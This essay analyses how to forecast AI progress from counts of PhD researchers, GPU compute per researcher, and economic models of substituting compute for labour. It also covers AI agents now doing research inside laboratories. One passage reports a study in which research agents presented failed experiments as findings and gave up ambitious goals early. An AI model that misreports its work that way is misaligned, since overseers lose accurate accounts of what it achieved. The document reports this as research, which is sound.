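Conference papers also include work by students, company employees and people outside North America. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received about 3,200 submissions in 2017 and about 21,600 in 2025, so submissions doubled roughly every three years. To recruit for their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. North America therefore produces only 3% or 4% as many new AI PhDs each year as there are people already publishing.

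But papers differ enormously in value, and reviewers can't judge it reliably. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI systems can also now write papers cheaply, so submissions may soon grow much faster than the number of human researchers.

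The leading laboratories don't regularly publish how many researchers they employ, but author lists give a rough idea. The AlphaGo Zero paper has 17 authors, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper from 2020 has 31, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 people. These numbers suggest that a frontier system now takes far more people than AlphaGo Zero did. They don't show a hundredfold increase in research effort, because Google's list includes engineers, managers and people who helped briefly.

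### From graduates to research effort

Research effort depends on everyone working in the field, not just the graduates who join each year. The narrow AI count adds up to 3,391 PhDs from 2010 to 2024. If all of them still do research and another 442 people graduate in 2025, the same number as in 2024, the workforce grows by 13%. If only 221 graduate, it still grows by 6.5%, so a halving of graduates would not mean a halving of research effort.

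The count is also misleading because a doctorate takes years to earn. The Computing Research Association found that, in departments that reported in both 2024 and 2025, doctorates rose by 14.4% while the number of new doctoral students fell by 12.8%. The record number of graduates comes from the large intakes of the early 2020s, so growth from this source will probably slow later in the decade.

Doctoral applications rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025 across 63 departments that the Computing Research Association followed. The number of PhDs therefore depends partly on how many places universities offer and who can accept them. Visas matter a great deal because at least 57% of computer-science doctoral students in the survey come from abroad. Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to decline as the American government revokes student visas.

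Many people contribute to research before they have a doctorate or without getting one. The departments reported 16,989 doctoral students in computer science, nearly nine for every PhD graduate. Aidan Gomez was still an undergraduate when he co-wrote the transformer paper, and Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper, has no PhD. American universities also awarded about 95,000 master's degrees in AI software-related subjects in 2024, almost 16 times the number of doctorates. Most of those master's graduates won't do research, but if one in twenty does, that adds nearly as many researchers as the year's PhD graduates.

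Where graduates work also matters for frontier AI. About 65% of the new AI PhDs in the narrow count went into industry in 2024, down from 77% in 2022. Stanford HAI concludes that all of the growth between 2022 and 2024 went to academia, but its chart shows academia taking 66 of the 80 additional graduates. The shift may not last, since industry's share of all computing PhDs fell to 54.8% in 2024 but recovered to 61.4% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association.

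Of the 288 AI PhDs who entered industry in 2024, only some joined companies that train frontier models. If a tenth of them joined the leading laboratories, that would be about 29 people. The laboratories also recruit experienced researchers from universities and from each other, so their research staff can grow quickly even in a year when the number of graduates falls. Because companies often keep their methods secret, a researcher who moves to one may no longer appear in the conference count while doing more to advance AI than before.

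### More researchers for the same progress

Even a perfect measure of effort wouldn't directly measure progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of what researchers are trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers.

Their best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Over four decades, the number of researchers needed to keep this up rose 18-fold. Growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, or by about 6.8% a year. A forecaster in the early 1970s who knew that research effort would rise 18-fold, and assumed that the rate of progress would rise in proportion, would have expected transistor counts to double every six weeks by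 the 2010s.

Chips would presumably have improved more slowly without the extra researchers. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of a skilled worker instead of counting researchers, so part of the 18-fold increase comes from more expensive equipment.

Tamay Besiroglu applied the same approach to machine learning in a 2020 thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, and found that the returns to additional researchers were also falling quickly. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Over the same years, NeurIPS submissions rose from about 1,500 to 6,700. If submissions track the number of researchers and the improvement was steady, progress per researcher fell by roughly 20% a year, three times as fast as in chips. This probably overstates the decline, because many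 of the new researchers were working on other problems.

A forecaster who extends the PhD trend should therefore expect each doubling of the field to add less progress than the one before. The size of the drop depends on the formula used to relate the number of researchers to progress, and on how much hardware the researchers have.

### Average researchers and the best ones

Headcounts also don't distinguish average researchers from the very best, a difference that mattered a lot in Pace's example. Whether the top researchers in a bigger field are much better depends on how talent is distributed.

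Suppose a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 2,000, and the newcomers are as talented on average as the people already there. If talent follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 researchers will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 2,000 will be 3.43 above it. On a scale like IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points, doubling the field raises the expected score of its best researcher by about three points. The gain is small because a normal distribution falls steeply at the far end.

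A power law falls much more slowly. With an exponent of 2, doubling the level cuts the number of people who reach it to a quarter. The best researcher's expected score then grows with the square root of the number of people, so doubling the field raises it by about 41%. If the least productive researcher scores 1, the best of 1,000 scores about 56 on average and the best of 2,000 about 79.

Under either distribution, doubling the field also doubles the expected number of people above any fixed level. If talent is normally distributed, a field of 1,000 has an average of 0.6 people who are more than 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and a field of 2,000 has 1.2. If human-level AI requires one insight that only someone above that level could have, a larger field helps a lot, even though its best researcher is only slightly better than the best in a smaller field.

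Measured performance looks more like the power law. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) examined 198 samples covering more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a power law usually fitted their performance better than a normal distribution. *How Popular Is Your Paper?* (Redner, 1998) found that among highly cited papers, the number with x citations falls roughly as 1/x³. That corresponds to the exponent of 2 in the example, although Redner counted papers rather than people.

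But output can be more unequal than talent. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, argued in 1957 that publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem, working on it well and knowing when to stop. If output is the product of eight such abilities, someone who is 50% better at each will produce about 25 times as much. Fame matters too, because well-known researchers attract more citations, better students and more chips. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the supply of fame or chips, so the best researcher's output would probably rise by less than 41%.

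Companies seem to value the best researchers far more than the rest. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers pay packages of $100 million or more, though some of that money may have been for their knowledge of competitors' methods. Still, the evidence as a whole suggests that researchers' output, at least, is closer to the power law than to the bell curve. The assumption that newcomers are as talented as existing researchers is more doubtful. If high pay and public attention have already drawn the most gifted people into AI, the next thousand researchers will include fewer of them.

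### AI agents as research labour

AI systems now do part of the work that these counts are meant to measure. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index is based on a scale that Epoch AI developed, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

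By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's most-used internal platform was running about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) at any one time.

Counting those agents as people gives an absurd answer. If 30,000 agents run all week, they work as many hours as 126,000 people with 40-hour jobs, about six times as many people as Grace and colleagues contacted. The 26% is also hard to convert into extra labour. If the tasks Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, if supervision takes a lot of time or many of the tasks are ones that nobody would have done by hand. The Next Web's *Anthropic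 says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code is now the constraint at the company.

Anthropic also rated itself, using its own models to judge the work from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. Its employees' estimates of their own output have a similar weakness. Quartz (2026) reports that in a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by a non-profit that tests AI systems, warns that people answer such questions inaccurately. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made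 them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents can do on their own by giving them the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. Each question went to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for the conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

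The agents proposed ideas much like the original authors' and tested them on small or artificial datasets. When an idea failed, they presented the failure as a finding. They sent their drafts to automated reviewers dozens of times without an acceptance, and responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

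Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and might have favoured their own approach to the question. Newer AI models may do better. But if the result holds more widely, agents currently add a lot of engineering labour and little of the judgement that Pace's peak researchers supply. A model that counts each agent as a researcher would then overstate progress where the main constraint is ideas, and be more accurate where it is writing code and running experiments.

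METR has since tried to measure the effect on progress directly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main estimate is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own work on research. Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even a 1.3-fold acceleration would be hard to explain from PhD numbers, which change by 10% or 15% in a year and take several years to respond to anything.

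## Measuring GPUs per researcher

The second of the two resources Pace considers is the GPU compute available to the average PhD. Researchers can predict very little from theory about which changes will improve a neural network, so they mostly find out by training one and seeing how well it does. A researcher with ten good ideas and enough GPUs to test two of them will achieve less than one with the same ideas and enough GPUs to test them all. Compute also limits the size of the networks they can test, and an idea that works in a small network may fail in a large one.

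### One idea, from a small trial to a full run

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) estimates how long well-known models take to train on university-owned hardware. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues timed a few training steps on each machine and extrapolated to the full run. They tested models including Pythia language models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

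Suppose a doctoral student has an idea for a better training method and has four A100s, a type of data-centre GPU. In three days, she can train the smallest Pythia model with her change and compare it with the published version. If the result looks good, she moves up to the one-billion-parameter model, which takes 18 days. The 6.9-billion-parameter model would take 170 days. In a year of uninterrupted use, she could try about 120 ideas at the smallest size, 20 at one billion parameters, or two at 6.9 billion.

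She would also have to wait for the chips. One researcher told Khandelwal and colleagues that the queue could last two to three days, and another said that waits were much longer around deadlines. A three-day wait can double the time for a three-day trial. The largest model would need four GPUs for 170 days, and few universities would let her keep them that long. Most academics can keep their GPUs for days at a time, and the better equipped for weeks, so she will probably never test her idea on a model with more than one billion parameters.

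A company researcher with 400 H100s, the next generation of chip, could test the same idea much faster. Training the largest Pythia model takes 32 days on eight H100s, or 256 GPU-days, so 400 of them would finish in about 15 hours if the work divided perfectly. Chips spend more time exchanging data as their number grows, but even at half that efficiency, training would take less than a day and a half. The researcher would face a long wait later, when the idea needs a test large enough to occupy much of the company's hardware.

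Software settings matter as well as the number of chips. With default settings, the one-billion-parameter model takes 41 days to train on four A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues cut this to 18 days with better settings, without changing the model or buying anything. Two groups with the same GPUs per researcher can therefore differ by a factor of two in how much they can test.

### Which chips and which researchers

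Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much hardware researchers can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so by ownership they would have almost none. Google owns a huge number, but it rents many to other companies and uses others for its own products, so its AI laboratory, DeepMind, can't use those chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) therefore counts the chips that each developer uses, whoever owns them. Some chips are still borderline cases, such as those Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* discusses whether to count only compute that a laboratory directly procures and controls. This narrow definition seems better for measuring compute per researcher, since a laboratory can't move its partner's chips to research.

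Researchers at a university share its GPUs, so the number per researcher depends on how long each person can use them as well as how many they get. A student who gets four GPUs for one week in every four has an average of one.

Chips also differ in speed. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The RTX 3090, a popular chip in universities, performs 70 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 989 trillion for an H100, so by top speed one H100 is worth about 14 RTX 3090s. In practice the gap is smaller. Four H100s train the one-billion-parameter Pythia in 8 days, while four RTX 3090s take 77 days, just under 10 times as long. Adjusting for top speed is imprecise, but simply counting GPUs ignores differences in speed entirely.

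The number of researchers is harder to find. Companies don't often publish staff counts, and those counts usually cover all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. When Epoch AI compared revenue per employee in May 2026, it had to assume that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept hiring at the average rate of the previous six months.

### What university researchers have

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers from 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the usual range was one to eight. Only 10% had access to H100s. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's hardware 3 out of 5 or lower, and 85% had no budget for renting more. Reserving a machine with eight A100s from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, while a university could buy a similar one for under $200,000.

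Most respondents adapted existing models or trained small ones, and only 17% trained language or vision models of up to a billion parameters from scratch. The survey also found big differences between universities. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so it may have attracted people with complaints.

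*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson et al., 2024) compared academic and industry hardware in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021. On average, teams with at least one industry author had hardware five times as powerful as that of academic teams, and about 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. The gap between universities and the leading laboratories is probably much larger now, because the comparison covers only published work, includes companies of every kind, and predates most of the laboratories' spending.

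Academic laboratories' share of the notable models in the top quarter for training compute also fell, from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% by the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

Money is a major reason academics use less compute than companies, but Besiroglu and colleagues give others. Running a large cluster takes specialist engineers, and universities seldom employ them. Several of the leading AI companies are also cloud providers. Academics also study a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute. So more GPUs alone would not lead universities to produce what companies do.

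There is a divide among universities too. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and found that large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their share of papers after deep learning took off in 2012. Ahmed and Wahed call the gap between large companies and the remaining universities the "compute divide".

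### How laboratories divide their compute

Laboratories have far more hardware, but they use only part of it for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 is 1.58 million, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. These totals include chips used for inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers.

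According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the cost was spread over two years, so it added $2 billion to the training figure and got a total of $5 billion for research and development. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models.

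*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, after both published their spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
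| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a guess about the cost of its video models. Without them it falls to about 12%.

Some of the remaining money paid for generating training data and training models that the companies never released, rather than for trying out ideas. Spending also overstates how much computation experiments use, because chips sit idle when a job fails or between runs. If final runs take 10% of the spending but get twice as many operations per dollar as the other work, they account for 18% of the operations.

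The choice of measure can greatly change the growth rate. OpenAI's total capacity grew 4.5-fold during 2025. But research and development took about half of that capacity that year, compared with roughly 74% of compute spending in 2024, so research capacity grew only about threefold, from around 284,000 H100-equivalents to 870,000. In dollars, Epoch AI puts research compute at $5 billion for 2024 and a projected $9 billion for 2025, which is less than double. The dollar figures cover whole years, the chip figures are for each December, and newer chips do more work per dollar.

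### An estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing allow a rough estimate of compute per employee. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure, so 2024 spending was about $2.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that by the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

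Annual compute spending per employee therefore rose from about $2.6 million to $7.5 million, even though the staff grew more than fivefold. The true rise was probably smaller, because the first figure is a whole year's spending divided by the December headcount, the year's highest.

Chips per researcher can be estimated in the same way. If Anthropic hired at a steady rate, it had about 2,500 employees at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at that date, or about 470 per employee, but some of those chips served customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion in compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Applying that share leaves about 310 H100-equivalents per employee. If a third of the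 employees do research, that is over 900 per researcher.

The third is a guess, and the total still includes final training runs. But a student with four A100s all year has only a little more than one H100-equivalent, so the gap would still be more than a hundredfold even if the estimate were several times too high.

AI agents now complicate both the GPU count and the researcher count. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that the company's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, overtook its monthly staff costs (excluding pay in shares) in April 2026. The value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September. The computing costs Anthropic far less than customer prices suggest. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Still, Claude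 increasingly runs experiments and writes code there, so some of the chips in the research total are being used to do researchers' work. OpenAI seems to be moving the same way. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

If agents take a growing share of the research chips, experiment compute per person will grow more slowly than total compute per person. If a forecaster counted the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform as researchers alongside its 5,300 employees, compute per researcher would fall almost sevenfold with no change in hardware.

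### Why the average misleads

Pace's phrase "the average PhD" is also misleading, because a few people have most of the chips. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers. The 500 at leading laboratories have 400 GPUs each, and the other 9,500 have one each. Together they have 209,500 GPUs, so the mean is about 21 per researcher and the median is 1.

If the laboratories double their chips, the mean rises to about 41, but the median stays at 1, and 95% of researchers can't run any extra experiments. If instead everyone outside the laboratories gets a second GPU, the median doubles while the mean rises only from 21 to 22.

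The right figure depends on where the important ideas come from. A forecaster who expects them from the leading laboratories should use 400 GPUs per researcher, while one who expects them from many small groups should use the median of 1. Either way, it is better to track the two groups separately than to combine them into a mean of 21, which is typical of neither.

### More chips or fewer people

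GPUs per researcher can rise because a field buys more chips or loses researchers. Suppose 1,000 researchers share 10,000 GPUs, and each can keep at most 12 busy with worthwhile experiments. They have ten each, so all the chips are in use. The ratio rises to 20 if the field buys another 10,000 GPUs or if half the researchers leave. In the first case, researchers can use 12,000 GPUs, 20% more than before. In the second, the 500 who remain can use only 6,000, 40% fewer than before.

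The limit isn't that sharp, because people with spare compute can test less promising ideas or run larger experiments. Economists have tried to estimate how far compute can replace people in this way. But a forecaster who sees only the ratio could easily be wrong about whether research will speed up or slow down. In North American computing departments, the number of new doctoral students fell by 12.8% in 2025. If the total number of students eventually falls by as much and the number of GPUs stays the same, GPUs per student will rise by about 15%, but that would be no reason to expect faster research.

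Anthropic's ratio rose for the opposite reason, because it hired quickly but increased its compute spending even faster. A falling ratio can also be good news. If a laboratory doubles its research staff and increases its stock of chips by 50%, each researcher has a quarter less compute, but the laboratory can probably do more research overall.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The number of GPUs per researcher matters less if researchers can test most good ideas with little compute, and some important ideas did need very little. One A100 running at a third of its top speed could repeat the original transformer's training run in about 21 hours. That excludes the failed attempts, but a student today could run many of those too. David Wu made large improvements to AlphaZero's method on about 27 GPUs.

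Small groups can also check other people's claims. When OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, researchers attributed much of its success to the contrastive loss, one part of its training method. Later controlled experiments showed that the contrastive loss mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that universities are the ideal place for such experiments, and that the delay in running these ones may have led the field to settle on one approach too early.

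Smaller companies may not need to repeat every experiment. They can read what the leaders publish, train on the output of the leaders' models, or learn from them that something is possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that such companies should spend less on experiments and a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence for it is weak.

The main counterargument is that small trials can give misleading results. Epoch AI points out that testing whether a method scales often takes a lot of compute, and that some innovations, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. So although the transformer took little compute to invent, a small trial would have understated its value.

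Suppose a new method is only 0.8 times as efficient as the old one in a small trial, but its relative efficiency rises by half with every tenfold increase in compute. It would be 1.2 times as efficient at ten times the compute, and 2.7 times as efficient at a thousand times. A student who tried it only at the smallest size would drop it. Another method might start out twice as efficient as the old one, but its relative efficiency might fall by 30% with every tenfold increase. It would look excellent in the small trial and be slightly worse than the old method at a hundred times the compute.

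Testing at several sizes and extending the trend reduces the risk. In the first example, a second trial with ten times the compute would show the method improving, but the two trials together would use eleven times as much compute as the first alone. The trend may also change at untested sizes, and only someone with enough compute for a much larger run would find out.

Nobody has good figures on how many useful ideas behave like this. If few do, four GPUs are enough to find most useful ideas, and the number of researchers deserves more weight in a forecast. If many do, a handful of companies will decide which ideas are adopted, and their experiment compute matters far more than the typical PhD's. The laboratories' budgets suggest that many do, since OpenAI would have had little reason to spend billions of dollars beyond its final training runs if it could have learned the same things from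 small experiments. But some of that money went on training data and unreleased models, and a well-funded company in a close race may run large experiments it doesn't strictly need.

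## Combining people and compute in one forecast

Turning counts of researchers and GPUs into a forecast requires a way to connect them to a date. Most forecasters who try this adapt a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In their version, researchers and chips combine into research input, which improves algorithms, and better algorithms multiply the value of training compute. Human-level AI arrives in the model when this adjusted compute passes a threshold.

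### From researchers and chips to a date

Let C be experiment compute and L research labour. Research input, F(C, L), is a single number for how much useful research the two produce together. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed. In Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, efficiency improves according to

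dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(C, L)^λ

The left side is the gain in efficiency per year, and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling research input makes progress about 1.4 times as fast.

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ × A^(φ−1) × F^λ. If φ is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, unless research input rises too. For example, with φ = 0 and λ = 1, a field that has made its algorithms ten times as efficient needs ten times the research input to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer chips.

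When efficiency grows steadily, its growth rate is λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of F. Economists call this ratio, λ/(1 − φ), the returns to research. If it equals 1, doubling research input eventually doubles efficiency.

The last step uses T, the training compute of the largest run. Effective compute is

E = A × T

and the forecast date is when E first reaches a threshold, E*.

Multiplying A by T assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, which may be wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that pretraining efficiency has improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. They illustrate the problem with an extreme alternative, in which capability equals T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but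 raising it from 100 to a million does nothing without more compute. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the estimates, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept building larger models, and might find different ones if compute stopped growing.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) put numbers into the basic version in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Since late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes two thirds of research spending and weight the two growth rates accordingly, which assumes that the company divides its money sensibly. With these weights, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, so the returns to research are close to 1.

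### How easily compute replaces people

The form of F matters because chips and researchers rarely grow at the same rate. A common choice is

F = (0.5C^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

where C and L are multiples of today's amounts, so C, L and F all start at 1. The exponent r determines how easily one input replaces the other. It gives an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − r). (At r = 0 the formula breaks down, and economists use its limit, the square root of C × L.)

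Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as much compute and hires nobody. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and F is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Because the two inputs have equal weight, ten times as many researchers with no new chips would give the same result.

| Elasticity | r | F with ten times one input | Highest F from raising one input alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | No limit |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | No limit |
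| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2 |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one with enough of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits research input. At 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research input.

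The rows differ fairly little for a tenfold change, but their limits are very different. A forecaster who expects staff and chips to grow roughly together can almost ignore the elasticity. The elasticity becomes important if AI systems start doing research, because the labour supply could then grow a thousandfold while chip factories take years to build.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how laboratories responded to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee. Their equation is

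ln(C/L) = elasticity × ln(w/p) + constant

where ln is the natural logarithm, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If w/p rises tenfold, compute per employee rises tenfold at an elasticity of 1, but only about threefold at 0.5.

The data consisted of 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two looked like strong substitutes.

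They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. They calculated this by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller trials. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. This time the estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

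The data are too weak to settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different but constant ratio would not change the first estimate. But the assumption also keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the second estimate comes from data in which one of the two inputs never varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. Their headcounts include people who don't do research, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

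They repeated the first estimate in several ways. It fell to 2.30 for DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, and to 1.49 for 2020 onwards, with a margin of error that includes 1. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies that people and compute are complements. With equal weights, 0.89 would still allow research input to rise about 300-fold on fixed compute, so the limit would be distant.

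Both of them are also among Cunningham's co-authors, and that paper calls their findings on substitution inconclusive.

### The dispute over a compute bottleneck

Forecasters argue about the elasticity mainly because of a possible software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. They usually treat this as a question about takeoff, but it also affects the arrival date, because AI already does some of the research.

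Tom Davidson sets out the sceptics' argument and replies to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research is similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold on today's chips. Other estimates from the wider economy give limits between about 2 and 100 times.

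Davidson thinks these figures exaggerate the bottleneck, for several reasons. Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, but a forecast of an intelligence explosion has to extend their curve over many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, and AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise in days or weeks.

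He thinks a limit below ten times today's pace is implausible, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant skilled labour, such as designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every part of the software. He puts r between −0.2 and 0, which means limited compute would not slow progress much until labour had grown by several powers of ten.

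Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and better algorithms let a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. Sceptics can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero. But the leading laboratories have taken a growing share of the world's chips, so the number of large experiments they can run may not have fallen.

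Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) supports the sceptics. He found that, roughly, the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. If that holds generally, AI researchers running small experiments would mostly find the less valuable ideas.

Davidson's limits also depend on giving compute and labour equal weight. If compute has a weight of two thirds, in line with Ho and Whitfill's guess about spending, the limit at r = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6, which is below what he considers plausible. He could move r closer to zero, but his range for r would then depend on compute's share of spending, which nobody outside the laboratories knows well.

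This share matters even if the elasticity is exactly 1 and there is no hard limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research, which have central values from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI. With returns above 1, a fully automated research workforce would improve itself faster than ideas got harder to find. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months if returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress.

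Ho and Whitfill point out that fixed compute changes this result. At an elasticity of 1, only labour's share of the returns still counts, which they put at one third. The range falls to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the acceleration fades. Davidson, by contrast, wrote that without a hard bottleneck the returns were comfortably high enough for an explosion.

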